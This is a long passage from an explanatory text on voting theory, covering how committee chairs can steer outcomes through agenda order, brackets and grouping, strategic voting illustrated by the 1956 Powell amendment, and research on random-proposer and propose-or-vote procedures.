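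The successive procedure can give the chair power even when there is a Condorcet winner. Members vote yes to an option only if they prefer it to all those remaining, so it fails unless more than half of them prefer it to everything behind it on the agenda. Bredereck and colleagues build the agenda from the back. The chair puts the wanted option last, where it wins by default if all the others fail. The chair then places in front of it the options that would fail against it alone, and keeps adding options that would fail against everything placed so far. If options remain but none of them would fail, no agenda can elect the wanted one.

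Suppose the chair of the fee committee wants 40, which beats 0 but loses to 10, 20 and 30. The chair therefore puts 0 second to last. 30 then gets only two votes if 0 and 40 come after it, because A and B prefer 0 and D prefers 40. In the same position, 10 would get two votes and 20 would get one, so all three can go at the front. On the agenda 10, 20, 30, 0, 40, the first four fees get one, one, two and two votes, and 40 wins by default.

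| Fee the chair wants | Agenda that elects it under the successive procedure |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 10 | 20, 30, 0, 40, 10 |
| 20 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| 30 | 20, 0, 10, 30, 40 |
| 40 | 10, 20, 30, 0, 40 |

In a sequential knock-out, the same members choose 20 under all of these agendas. Under the successive procedure, a Condorcet winner is certain to win only if it is in one of the last two places on the agenda. No option placed before it can get a majority, but the Condorcet winner can fail if it comes up earlier, as 20 did when the committee voted on it first.

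Bredereck and colleagues used PrefLib, a public library of preference data, to study how much real chairs could change the result. For each of 135 sets of rankings with an odd number of voters, they counted the options other than the original winner that some agenda would elect.

| Average share of other options that could win | 3 or 4 options | 5 or more options |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential knock-out | 0.0% | 3.5% |
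| Successive procedure | 15.7% | 8.1% |

The averages are geometric means, which give less weight to cases where the chair has many options to choose from. Also, only 27 of the sets had five or more options. Still, the low figures for the sequential knock-out fit the evidence that few real elections lack a Condorcet winner. Bredereck and colleagues conclude that parliaments using the successive procedure should switch to the sequential knock-out.

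### A chair with incomplete information

Now suppose the chair knows only parts of the members' rankings, such as that a member prefers both 10 and 20 to 40. Bredereck and colleagues show that telling whether an option could still win on a given agenda is then NP-hard under either procedure. This means that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

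This difficulty is a weak safeguard, because it comes from long lists of options. With only a few options, the calculation is manageable even for many voters. If members vote in blocs of different sizes, the calculation is hard with as few as three options, but only when the bloc sizes are enormous, much larger than the seat counts of real parties.

A chair may also want to know whether an option will win regardless of the missing preferences. This is easy to work out for the successive procedure but hard for the sequential knock-out.

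Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, study a chair who knows nothing about how members will vote. The committee has to rank all the options, as a hiring committee does in case its first choice declines the offer. The chair puts pairs to the vote one at a time, and the winner of each vote ranks above the loser. If x ranks above y and y ranks above z, then x also ranks above z, and the chair can no longer call a vote between x and z.

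One mistake the chair should avoid is missing a chance to settle two comparisons with one vote. Suppose a chair likes the low school budget best, then medium, then high, and the households have already ranked medium above high. If the chair now calls a vote between low and medium, low wins and automatically ranks above high too, which gives the chair's whole ranking. If the chair calls a vote between low and high instead, high wins and low ends up last.

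The other mistake is to risk losing two comparisons in one vote. Suppose the chair prefers x to both y and z, and z already ranks above y. If the chair puts x against y first and x loses, x also falls below z. If the chair puts x against z first and x loses, the chair can still call a vote between x and y.

The chair can avoid both mistakes by running a series of sequential knock-outs. In the first, the chair's two least favourite options meet, the winner meets the third least favourite, and so on up to the chair's favourite. The final winner takes first place in the ranking. The chair then repeats the procedure with the remaining options to fill each lower place.

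Curello and Sinander prove that, however the members vote, no other series of votes could have produced a ranking that agrees with the chair's on every pair where the actual ranking does, and on at least one more.

A chair who cares only about first place can still gain from knowing the majority preference. Take the four-option example in which v can win although every voter prefers z, and suppose the chair ranks the options v, z, y, x. The strategy starts with the agenda x, y, z, v, which elects z, and the full ranking is z, v, x, y. A chair who knew the majority preference could have elected v with the agenda z, y, x, v, but those votes produce the ranking v, x, y, z, which puts the chair's second favourite last. Neither ranking is unambiguously closer to the chair's, because each agrees with it on a pair where the other does not.

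When a group chooses a single option, putting the chair's least favourites first still has an advantage. The winner has beaten every option the chair likes better, because those options all entered later. The group therefore never adopts an option when the chair and a majority both prefer the same alternative.

### Drawing the bracket

The chair's problem is harder in a bracket. When n is a power of two, n options can be arranged in n!/2ⁿ⁻¹ brackets, which is 3 for four options, 315 for eight, about 639 million for 16 and more than 10²⁶ for 32.

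In computer science, the tournament fixing problem is to decide whether some bracket makes the chair's favourite win, given the result of every pairwise vote. The favourite must be in the top cycle, but this is not sufficient, because the bracket requires a particular pattern of wins. With eight options, the favourite must beat three others, one that has already won no pairwise votes, one that has won one and one that has won two.

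Haris Aziz and others proved in 2014 that deciding whether some bracket makes a chosen option win is NP-hard, as Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods*. Exact methods can still avoid trying every bracket by working up from small groups. For example, an option can win a group of eight if the group can be split into two groups of four so that the option can win one and beats some option that can win the other.

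The fastest known methods take about 2ⁿ steps for n options, times a factor that grows much more slowly. For 16 options, 2ⁿ is 65,536, and for 32 it is about 4.3 billion. Committees rarely consider more than 32 options, so the computation is little obstacle for a chair with a computer.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* that rigging a knock-out vote for a favourite option is manageable if few options lose to it or few options beat it.

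The first case is straightforward because the winner of a bracket with n options has to beat log₂ n others. A favourite that beats ℓ options can therefore win only if n is at most 2ˡ. So when ℓ is small, either the favourite cannot win or there are few enough options for an exact method to work.

The second case relies on rearranging the bracket. Suppose the favourite wins, but in some round no option that beats the favourite drops out. Then the favourite would beat every loser of that round. The chair can skip the round and let the winners continue in one half of the draw while the losers play their own bracket in the other. The favourite still wins its half, then beats whichever loser reaches the final. If fewer than log₂ n options beat the favourite, the chair can repeat this until every round eliminates at least one of them, as long as any remain. The search only needs to cover these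 brackets.

The problem is also manageable if reversing a few pairwise results would make majority preference transitive. Liu and colleagues show that it is not enough for only a few cycles to contain the favourite, which answers a question Wang and colleagues left open. The problem stays NP-hard even when removing a single pairwise result would take the favourite out of every cycle. It also stays hard when there are no cycles among the options that beat the favourite and none among those it beats.

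A chair may also be unsure how some votes would go. Suppose the chair wants z in the four-option example but doesn't know whether y or z would win a vote between them. The bracket with semi-finals x against y and z against v elects z either way, because x knocks out y. *On Controlling Knockout Tournaments Without Perfect Information* (Blažej, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for finding the bracket with the best chance of electing the chair's preferred option. The method is practical when only a few results are uncertain and the certain ones are close to transitive. If either condition fails, the problem can be as hard as before.

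### When every option can win

With four options, the chair can never choose the winner freely by arranging the bracket. An option must beat two others to win, so a free choice would require eight pairwise wins, but there are only six pairwise votes. With eight options, each must beat three others, which requires 24 wins from 28 votes, so this count doesn't rule out a free choice.

De Baets and De Santis (2024), in *Knockout Tournaments Admitting All Candidates as Winners*, construct a committee of nine members whose rankings let any of eight options win with a suitable bracket. For each option, the table shows the options it beats and a bracket that elects it. The first two pairs in each bracket form one half of the draw.

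| Option | Beats | First-round pairs that elect it |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, e | a–b, c–d; e–f, g–h |
| b | c, d, f, g | b–c, d–a; f–g, h–e |
| c | d, e, f, h | c–f, d–a; h–b, e–g |
| d | a, e, h | d–a, h–b; e–f, g–c |
| e | b, f, g | e–f, g–h; b–c, d–a |
| f | a, d, g, h | f–g, h–e; a–b, c–d |
| g | a, c, d, h | g–h, a–b; c–e, f–d |
| h | a, b, e | h–a, e–f; b–c, g–d |

Option h, for example, loses to four of the other seven. In its bracket, h beats a, e beats f, b beats c and g beats d. Then h beats e, b beats g, and h beats b in the final.

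The construction extends to any 2ⁿ options with n at least 3 and needs only 4n − 3 voters, which is 13 voters for 16 options and 37 for 1,024. With 16 or more options, the chair still has this freedom even if a rule prevents two named options from meeting before the final, as a sports cup does with its top seeds.

The rankings can also come from a crowd. De Baets and De Santis consider one of random size, in which each member picks at random one of the committee's rankings or one extra ranking. With eight options and an average of about 394 voters, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that any of the 28 pairwise results changes. But De Baets and De Santis still designed the mix of rankings for this purpose. Their work shows how far a chair's power could go in principle, and the PrefLib results suggest that real groups seldom come near that limit.

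### The flying club

When the list of options is long, a chair may be tempted to put groups of options to the vote instead of single ones. This gives the chair another way to exclude a Condorcet winner, because an option can be eliminated with its group without losing an individual vote.

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) describe a large flying club, to which they belonged, that had to decide how many aircraft to keep and of which types. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

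The fee committee shows how grouping can work. Suppose members vote for whichever group contains the fee they like best, and the chair wants 40:

| Vote | For the first group | For the second group | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30 or 40, against 10 or 20 | A, D, E | B, C | 0, 30 or 40 |
| 0 or 40, against 30 | A, B, D | C, E | 0 or 40 |
| 0 against 40 | A, B | C, D, E | 40 |

The first vote eliminates 20, although 20 would beat each of the other fees.

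The plan fails if members vote to avoid the group containing the fee they like least. A and B like 40 least, while C, D and E like 0 least. The first group contains both fees, so all five members reject it, and 20 then beats 10. The chair therefore has to predict how members compare groups as well as which fees they like. Plott and Levine handle this by assuming that each member uses one of several decision rules, with a certain probability for each.

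They tested the theory in the laboratory and concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". Their 1975 working paper, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, reports several series of experiments alongside the club's vote. It claims that the way a group sorts its options for voting strongly influences what it chooses, and that the influence is regular enough to model mathematically.

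*Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a follow-up study, accepts that the earlier laboratory experiments leave little doubt about the effect, but notes that they severely restricted conversation among members. Members who can talk freely might notice that a popular option is about to be eliminated along with its group, or agree to vote together to save it. The club's vote took place outside the laboratory, but it was a single meeting that nobody could repeat with a different agenda.

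### Choosing the list

If majority preference is transitive, a chair who controls the list can elect any option without these calculations, by leaving out everything that beats it. In the fee committee, where the majority ranking is 20, 30, 10, 40, 0, leaving out 20 elects 30 under every order and bracket. Leaving out 30 as well elects 10. To elect 40, the chair must leave out 10, 20 and 30, which leaves only 40 and 0.

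The lower the chair's favourite is in the majority ranking, the more options the chair has to leave off the list, and the easier it is for members to notice. The chair's power also depends on nobody else being able to add to the list. If any member can propose 20, the chair can no longer stop it.

Adding options helps a chair much less when majority preference is transitive, because a new option either beats all the others and wins or leaves the result unchanged. When majority preference is cyclic, a new option can change the result without winning, as v did when it joined x, y and z in the earlier example.

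Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) consider a chair who alone decides which policies come up for a vote but still needs a majority for each proposal. That requirement may not protect sincere voters much. In the council's dispute over schools and roads, two of the three members supported the change at each step, but all three liked the final budget less than the one they started with.

### Random proposers

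Another way to limit the chair is to have a different person propose each time. Gersbach and Valkanova (2025), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, study a procedure with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a randomly drawn member proposes an option, which then faces the winner of the previous round. In their model, the group is very large, the options lie on a scale, and everyone knows how the members' favourites are distributed. Each member's loss is the square of the distance between the final result and their favourite.

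The last proposer has the most power. Suppose the median favourite is a fee of 20 and the current winner is 4. Since members judge by distance, a majority prefers any fee between 4 and 36 to 4. The last proposer can therefore get any fee in that range, and someone who wants 40 will propose 36. But if the current winner is 20, no proposal can beat it.

This gives earlier proposers a reason to be moderate. Suppose there are two rounds, the favourites are spread evenly from 0 to 40, and the first proposer wants 8. If 8 becomes the current winner, the final fee can be anything from 8 to 32, depending on who proposes last. The first proposer's average loss is then about 230, whereas proposing 20 guarantees a loss of 12² = 144. Even a member who wants 0 does better by proposing 20, with a certain loss of 400, than by proposing 0, with an average loss of 533. Everyone therefore proposes 20 in the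 first round, and the group adopts it after the second.

The exact condition for two rounds to be enough is a statement about the members at the ends of the scale. Let the scale run from 0 to 1, with median M, mean μ and variance σ². If M is at least ½, the condition is

σ² ≥ M² − μ².

Moving μ² to the left gives the average squared favourite. This is the expected loss for a member at 0, the bottom of the scale, if the result were the favourite of a member drawn at random. The right side becomes the loss for the member at 0 if the result is the median. So the condition holds if this member would prefer the median for certain to a random member's favourite. If M is below ½, the same test applies to the member at the top of the scale.

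A divided group can fail this test. Suppose the current fee is 4, and 60 per cent of members want a fee of about 36 while 40 per cent want about 4. A member of the minority who proposes 36 is sure to have a loss of 32² = 1,024. Proposing 4 reduces the average loss to 614, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the last proposer also wants 4. With two rounds, the fee therefore has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent chance of staying at 4, although a majority prefers 36.

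Even then, two rounds are enough if either the current option or the first proposer's favourite lies outside the far tail of the distribution. Otherwise the group may need more rounds. It misses the Condorcet winner only if everyone who proposes before the last round comes from that tail. The tail never contains more than half the members, so with six rounds the chance of missing it is at most (½)⁵, or about 3.1 per cent. This gives Gersbach and Valkanova's result that a group finds the Condorcet winner in six rounds with a probability above 96.8 per cent, for any distribution in the broad class they consider.

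### Testing the assumptions

The argument depends on there being an option that no other option can beat, because an early proposer uses it as insurance. There may be no such option when people vote on budgets for both schools and roads together. Gersbach and Valkanova suggest that random proposers would settle a cycle, in which every option loses to some other, by chance, but they leave the details to future research.

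Suppose that in each round of the school budget example, a household drawn at random makes the proposal, thinking only about the next vote. If the current budget is low, the Archers would keep it, while the Bakers and Coopers both prefer high, the only budget that can beat it, and would propose that. Whatever the current budget is, one household in three would keep it and two in three would replace it with the one that beats it. After six rounds, each budget has a 30 to 35 per cent chance of being the final one. No chair controls the result, which is close to a random draw among the three budgets.

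The second assumption is that everyone knows the distribution of favourites. In practice, a member who wants to propose the median has to guess where it is. Gersbach and Valkanova expect that the group would still approach the Condorcet winner, but might need more rounds.

A simple calculation supports this if the errors are independent. Suppose five proposers each try to name the median fee, and each is off by up to 4 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. Sincere voters keep the best guess so far, and the best of five is off by about 0.7 on average. The last proposer cannot move the result further from the median than that guess. If all five rely on the same misleading poll, extra rounds do not help.

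The result also depends on how a member's loss grows with distance. If the loss were proportional to the distance instead of its square, a miss of 20 would be twice as bad as a miss of 10. In the evenly spread group, the member who wants 8 would then expect a loss of 12 from either proposal and have no reason to choose the median.

### Propose or vote

Gersbach (2025), in *Propose or Vote*, removes even the random draw when the procedure works best. Each member chooses either to propose an option or to vote. If only one member proposes, the group adopts that proposal without a vote. If two or more do, two of their proposals, drawn at random, go to a vote among the members who chose to vote. If nobody proposes, the result is the favourite of a member drawn at random.

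With an odd number of members, the procedure has an equilibrium in which the median member proposes their own favourite and everyone else chooses to vote. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Nobody except the median member can improve their result by proposing, because proposers give up their vote. In the fee committee, C proposes 20. If D proposed 40, the voters would be A, B and E, and 20 would win by 2 to 1. If A proposed 10, D and E would vote for 20, which would win again.

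With an even number of members, the two middle members propose in one equilibrium, but other equilibria can be worse. Gersbach gives an example with four members whose favourites are −4, −3, 3 and 4. Suppose the two extreme members propose their favourites and the two middle members vote. Their votes tie, and a coin toss decides between −4 and 4. If the member at −4 gave up proposing, the group would adopt 4 without a vote, and that member's loss would rise from an average of 32 to 64. If the member at −3 proposed something instead of voting, that member's average loss would rise from 25 to more than 32. Neither member would gain from the change, so the extreme result can persist.

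Gersbach's remedy is to replace the single vote on the proposals with a sequential knock-out and, when the number of members is even, to add an artificial voter with a randomly drawn favourite. Gersbach proves, under some technical conditions, that the only equilibrium is then the one in which the median member proposes.

This procedure relies even more on members knowing each other's favourites, because a lone proposer faces no vote. If D wrongly believed that most members wanted a high fee and was the only one to propose, the committee would adopt 40. Random proposers are safer in this respect, since every proposal must beat the current option. Gersbach knows of no real institution that uses the full procedure, but some parliaments separate the right to propose from the right to vote. The Speaker of the House of Commons, for example, may propose procedural motions but votes only to break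 a tie.

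## What changes when voters look ahead?

In Gersbach and Valkanova's procedure, members consider later votes when they make a proposal. They can also do this when they vote, which may lead them to vote against an option they like. If members know the agenda and one another's preferences, we can work out exactly what will happen. Robin Farquharson pioneered this analysis in *Theory of Voting* (1969), and in 1978 Richard McKelvey and Richard Niemi formalised the method now in use.

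### The Powell amendment

In 1956, the US House of Representatives considered a bill to give states federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, who represented Harlem, proposed to deny the money to any state that did not comply with the Supreme Court's rulings against segregation. Miller divides the House into three groups, none of which has a majority:

| Group | Best | 2nd | Worst |
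|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Bill |

If everyone votes sincerely, Northern Democrats and Republicans pass the amendment, and then Southern Democrats and Republicans defeat the amended bill. The actual votes followed this pattern. The House adopted the amendment by 225 to 192, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, and rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

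To work out how voters who look ahead would vote, we start with the last vote and work backwards, a method called backward induction. Only two outcomes are left at the last vote, so nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less.

| First vote | Last vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment passes | Amended bill against no bill | No bill |
| Amendment fails | Bill against no bill | Bill |

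The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between no bill and the unamended bill. Both groups of Democrats prefer the unamended bill, so Northern Democrats vote against an amendment they support, and the bill passes. Republicans get their worst outcome but cannot prevent it, because they are already voting for the amendment and against the bill.

This reasoning assumes that members vote as if their own vote will decide the result. Voting this way leaves them no worse off when their vote is not decisive. With the actual figures, 17 members would have had to switch sides to defeat the amendment by 209 to 208.

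### Was the cycle real?

A killer amendment causes a bill to fail when it would otherwise have passed. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, by Finocchiaro and Jenkins, explains that this requires a cycle. The bill must beat having no bill, the amended bill must beat the original, and having no bill must beat the amended bill. The House voted on the last two pairs in 1956 but never on the first.

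William Riker believed that the unamended bill had majority support. Mackie (2003) recounts in *Assuming irrational actors* that Riker first argued there was either a natural cycle or strategic voting by opponents of school aid. In a later version, Riker dropped the natural cycle and argued that members who wanted both aid and desegregation could not vote against the amendment because of their constituents.

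Several critics, including Mackie, question whether most Southern Democrats supported even the unamended bill. If they preferred no bill, their votes and the Republicans' would have defeated the bill with or without the amendment. Mackie also objects to Riker's explanation because the members who failed to vote strategically on the amendment in 1956 voted strategically when the same issues came up in 1957.

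The best evidence for Riker's view comes from party officials' counts of how members intended to vote, which Evans and colleagues found in 2003, according to Finocchiaro and Jenkins. The officials recorded enough Southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" on the unamended bill for it to pass easily.

Later votes suggest the opposite, but they concerned different bills and partly different members. Clinton and Meirowitz (2003), in *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*, note that in 1957 the House killed, by 208 to 203, a school-aid bill that lacked the amendment. In 1960, the House adopted another Powell amendment by 218 to 181 (Voteview, *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*). It then passed the amended bill by 206 to 189, so that year's amendment was not a killer amendment.

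Clinton and Meirowitz also tested whether members in 1956 expected the amendment to make the bill fail. If they did, voting for the amendment would have been equivalent to choosing no school aid. They used 452 votes over three Congresses to estimate how members perceived each outcome. A model that treated the two outcomes as the same fitted the votes much worse than one that let them differ. Republicans came closest to treating them as the same, as we would expect if some of them supported the amendment to kill the bill. But the estimates for Democrats were imprecise, and the test assumed that members' preferences did not change between Congresses.

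The danger to the bill was public knowledge before the vote. *The Powell Amendment*, a March 1956 article in the Harvard Crimson, predicted that the amendment would probably end any chance of school aid because Southern senators would block the amended bill after the House passed it.

### A Condorcet winner is still safe

If Republicans had preferred the unamended bill to the amended one, the unamended bill would have been the Condorcet winner, and sincere voters would have passed it. Republicans could have tried to defeat it by voting for the amendment, but Northern Democrats could have stopped them by voting against the amendment. Miller uses this example to show that one group's strategic voting can cancel out another's.

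When there is a Condorcet winner, voters who look ahead always elect it. This holds for every binary agenda, meaning any series of votes with two choices each, even if a choice is between groups of options. If the Condorcet winner, W, is one of the two options in a last vote, it wins because a majority prefers it to any other option. In the vote before that, one choice leads to W and the other leads either to W as well or to an option that W beats, so W wins again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier vote, back to the first, so W is the final result.

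With strategic voters, even the successive procedure selects the Condorcet winner. When the fee committee voted on 20 first, its sincere members rejected it and ended up with 30. If members look ahead, A, B and C know that rejecting 20 will lead to 30, so they vote for 20 and it passes 3 to 2.

Voters who look ahead also defeat the chair who wanted a fee of 40 and set the group 0, 30 and 40 against the group 10 and 20. The first group would lead to 30 and the second to 20, so A, B and C vote for the second. They need to know which fee would win from each group, but not how other members feel about groups of fees.

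### What foresight does to a cycle

When three options form a cycle, sincere voters in a sequential knock-out choose the last option to enter, while strategic voters choose the option that beats it, as the Powell example shows. If the school budgets enter in the order low, medium, high, sincere households end up with the high budget and strategic households with the medium one.

In the four-option example from earlier, the three voters rank the options, from best to worst, as x, y, z, v; y, z, v, x; and z, v, x, y. By majority vote, x beats y, y beats z and v, z beats x and v, and v beats x. If the agenda is z, y, x, v, sincere voters adopt v, although all three prefer z to v.

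Strategic voters look ahead to the last vote, where x would lose to v but y or z would beat v. When y meets x, the choice is therefore really between y and v. Voter 1 likes x best but v least, and so votes for y. In the first vote, y beats z, and y goes on to win.

The winner now depends only on which option comes last:

| Last on the agenda | Options that beat it | Strategic winner |
|---|---|---|
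| x | z, v | z |
| y | x | x |
| z | y | y |
| v | y, z | y |

Option v can no longer win under any agenda. A chair who wants x, y or z can still get it, but must now allow for strategic voting when choosing which option to put last.

### A shortcut for longer agendas

Working through every possible series of votes soon becomes tedious. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found a shortcut, which Banks sets out in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*. The method starts a list with the last option on the agenda, then works backwards, adding each option that beats everything already on the list. The last option added is the strategic winner. For the agenda z, y, x, v, the list starts with v. Option x loses to v and is left off, y beats v and is added, and z loses to y and is left off, so y wins.

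To prove that this works, we show that the survivor of the earlier votes wins if it beats everything on the list of options still to come, and that otherwise the newest option on the list wins. This is true for the last vote, when the list contains one option. Now suppose it is true for the later votes, and consider an earlier vote between a survivor S and a new option A.

If A does not beat every option on the list, choosing A leads to the newest option on the list. S then wins if it beats every option on the list, and otherwise choosing S also leads to the newest option. If A does beat every option on the list, A joins the list and would win if chosen. S can then win only by beating A and all the other options on the list.

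Looking ahead can stop a council from drifting to a budget that every member likes less than the original. In the earlier example, members P, Q and R voted on spending for schools and roads, and sincere voting took them from 110 for each to 167 for each in four steps. If those five budgets form one agenda, in the same order, the method's list starts with (167, 167). The budget (72, 72) loses to it, (129, 72) beats it and joins the list, (129, 129) loses to (129, 72), and (110, 110) beats both budgets on the list. Strategic members therefore keep (110, 110). In the first vote, P and R realise that moving to (129, 129) would lead to (129, 72), which both like less than (110, 110).

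### The uncovered set and the Banks set

We can rule out v in the four-option example without checking any agenda. One option covers a second if it beats the second and everything the second beats. Option z covers v because z beats both v and x, the only option that v beats. The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers, here x, y and z. Miller introduced the idea in 1980 and showed that strategic voters in a sequential knock-out always choose from this set.

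We can prove this with the shortcut. Suppose C covers D, and D wins. D must beat everything else on the list, so C cannot be on it, because C beats D. But C also beats everything D beats, so it beat everything on the list when its turn came and should have joined. This contradiction shows that D cannot win.

If every voter prefers one option to another, the first covers the second. Strategic voters in a sequential knock-out therefore never adopt an option when another on the agenda is better for everyone.

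An option is uncovered exactly when it beats every other option either directly or in two steps, by beating something that beats the other option. Option v fails this test because it needs three steps to reach z, through x and y.

But an uncovered option cannot always win. In an example from Banks with nine options, option 1 is uncovered but beats only options 2, 7, 8 and 9. Options 7, 8 and 9 form a cycle, so at most two of them can be on a list that ends with option 1. Whichever two are on the list, another option beats both of them as well as options 1 and 2. Option 4 does so if they are 7 and 8, option 5 if they are 7 and 9, and option 6 if they are 8 and 9. So one of these three options always joins the list after option 1 or keeps option 1 off it.

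Banks showed that an option X can win exactly when there is a list ending with X in which each option beats all those before it and no option outside the list beats everything on it. Later writers call the set of such options the Banks set. The chair can elect X by putting the list at the end of the agenda in reverse order, so that X enters first among the listed options. No option that enters earlier can join the list, so X wins. Conversely, whenever X wins, the shortcut produces a list of this kind.

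In the four-option example, the Banks set is the same as the uncovered set. If there is a Condorcet winner, both sets contain only that option. Banks proved that if there is none, at least three options can win, so the chair then keeps some power. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton show that when members choose the agenda themselves and look ahead while doing so, the possible results of a sequential knock-out are again the Banks set.

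This limit applies only to sequential knock-outs. Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz argue in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* that committees and legislatures, including Congress, often use other kinds of agenda. When these are allowed, the agenda has more influence on the result, even if everyone votes strategically.

### Early entry now helps

Sincere voting favours options that enter a sequential knock-out late, but strategic voting favours those that enter early. The table shows where the winner enters in each of the 12 agendas for the four-option example.

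| Winner's place on the agenda | Sincere voting | Strategic voting |
|---|---|---|
| First or second | 0 | 8 |
| Third | 3 | 4 |
| Last | 9 | 0 |

In general, a strategic winner still wins if the chair moves it earlier. Suppose X wins and then swaps places with A, the option just before it. A is now considered for the list before X is. If A fails to join, nothing changes. If A joins, it must beat everything already on the list. Since A could not join after X in the original order, X must beat A. X therefore still joins, and the remaining options now have to beat A as well as everything they faced before, so they still fail to join and X wins.

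This matters most for the status quo, which parliaments that use the amendment procedure usually put last. With strategic voters, the status quo wins only if it is the Condorcet winner, because any option that beats it can join the list. With sincere voters, it needs to beat only the survivor of the earlier votes, as it did in 1956. Miller notes that when the two kinds of voting produce different results in a sequential knock-out, a majority always prefers the strategic result.

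### The successive procedure in reverse

Under the successive procedure, strategic voters in effect hold a sincere sequential knock-out in reverse order. If all but the last two options have failed, the one a majority prefers wins. When voting on the option before those, members compare it with that winner, and so on back to the first option. Apesteguia and colleagues credit this result to Miller's 1977 work.

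When voters look ahead, the first option in a three-way cycle wins. If the school budgets come up in the order low, medium, high, the households know that rejecting low will lead to medium, because medium beats high. The Archers and Coopers form a majority that prefers low to medium, so they accept low immediately.

When voters look ahead, any option in the top cycle can win under the successive procedure, as in a sincere knock-out. A sequential knock-out with such voters narrows the possible results further. On the agenda v, x, y, z, members know that rejecting v will lead to x, since y beats z and x beats y. Voters 2 and 3 prefer v to x, so the group accepts v in the first vote, although everyone prefers z to v.

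When voters are strategic, the chair's choice of procedure therefore matters as well as the order of the options. The agenda v, x, y, z elects v under the successive procedure, but no order elects v in a sequential knock-out.

### Do people really look ahead?

Strategic voters have to predict every later vote, and laboratory experiments suggest that people often need practice to do this. In experiments by Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt (1989), committees chose among three options in two votes. Members tended to vote sincerely at first, and strategic voting became more common when the same committee repeated the same agenda.

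Legislators have more experience, but their real preferences are harder to observe. Researchers usually estimate these from interest-group ratings or past votes, then check whether members voted sincerely or strategically. Clinton and Meirowitz point out that such estimates may not be neutral, because strategic voting can affect the votes they are based on. Among studies of individual bills, work on a 1977 Senate minimum-wage vote found little strategic voting, while studies of a 1985 farm bill and a 1989 House minimum-wage vote found evidence of it.

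Clinton and Meirowitz also examined an early case, the Compromise of 1790. According to the traditional account, Thomas Jefferson hosted a dinner at which Alexander Hamilton and James Madison agreed that the capital would move to the Potomac and the federal government would take on the states' war debts. If members of the House knew of this deal, they should have seen a vote for the new capital as a vote for the whole package. But judging by the voting records, members who voted on the capital do not seem to have expected the debt measure to pass.

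Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched the House's votes from 1953 to 2004 for killer amendments. Of 134 measures that failed on a recorded final vote, the House had amended 26 by an earlier recorded vote. After checking how members divided on each vote and what the debates were about, they found five amendments that looked like real killers, including the one to the 1956 school bill. This suggests that successful killer amendments are rare, but the count could not include bills that leaders kept from a vote for fear of such an amendment.

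A killer amendment should never succeed if the bill's supporters look ahead and vote accordingly. *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (2003) examines the political pressures that stop them from doing so. Members may know that passing an amendment will sink the bill but be unable to explain a vote against the amendment to their constituents. All five killer amendments identified before Finocchiaro and Jenkins's search concerned race, an issue that voters followed closely. A Northern Democrat who voted against the Powell amendment to save school aid might have seemed to support segregation.

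*Sincere versus Sophisticated Voting in Congress*, by Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo (2010), also concludes that strategic voting is rare. This need not mean that members are short-sighted. Miller cites work by David Austen-Smith showing that if proposers look ahead, they may choose proposals on which sincere and strategic members would vote the same way. For example, Northern Democrats could have tried to persuade Powell not to propose the amendment. Had they succeeded, the voting record would have shown only sincere votes on the bill.

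## Which order of votes is safest when voters do not know each other's preferences?

If members know one another's preferences and look ahead, they elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, whatever the agenda. In practice they often have to guess those preferences, and a member may then vote against a compromise in the hope that a favourite will face a weaker opponent later. Such votes can defeat a Condorcet winner even when everyone's preferences are single-peaked.

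### How a compromise can fall at the first vote

*Content-based agendas and qualified majorities in sequential voting* (Kleiner and Moldovanu, 2017) gives an example with three voters and three options numbered 1 to 3 along the scale.

| Voter | Best | 2nd | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| M | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Option 2 is the median peak and beats each of the others by 2 votes to 1. Suppose the chair puts 1 against 2, and then the winner against 3. If everyone votes sincerely, 2 wins both votes. But if H votes in the first vote for 1, H's least favourite option, 1 beats 2. M and H then vote for 3 over 1, so H's favourite wins.

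L could prevent this by voting for 2 in the first vote, and would do so if L knew that M prefers 3 to 1. But if M ranks the options 2, 1, 3, then 1 would beat 3 in the last vote, and L would have good reason to support 1. If L doesn't know M's ranking, L may therefore vote for 1. H may also vote for 1, hoping that 3 will beat it in the last vote.

Suppose each voter is equally likely to hold any of the four single-peaked rankings and knows only their own. H's first vote matters only if the other two voters split. If H then votes for 1, option 3 wins with probability 3/4, and otherwise 1 wins. If H votes for 2, option 3 wins with probability 1/2, and otherwise 2 wins. Voting for 1 is better for H if 2 is worth less to H than the midpoint between H's worst and best options.

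If all voters value their middle option this little, there is an equilibrium in which those who like 3 best vote for 1 in the first vote and everyone else votes sincerely. The group then fails to choose the Condorcet winner with probability 3/16, or about 19 per cent. In half of those cases 1 wins, which is the worst result for the voter who likes 3 best but voted for 1.

### Pairing the extremes first

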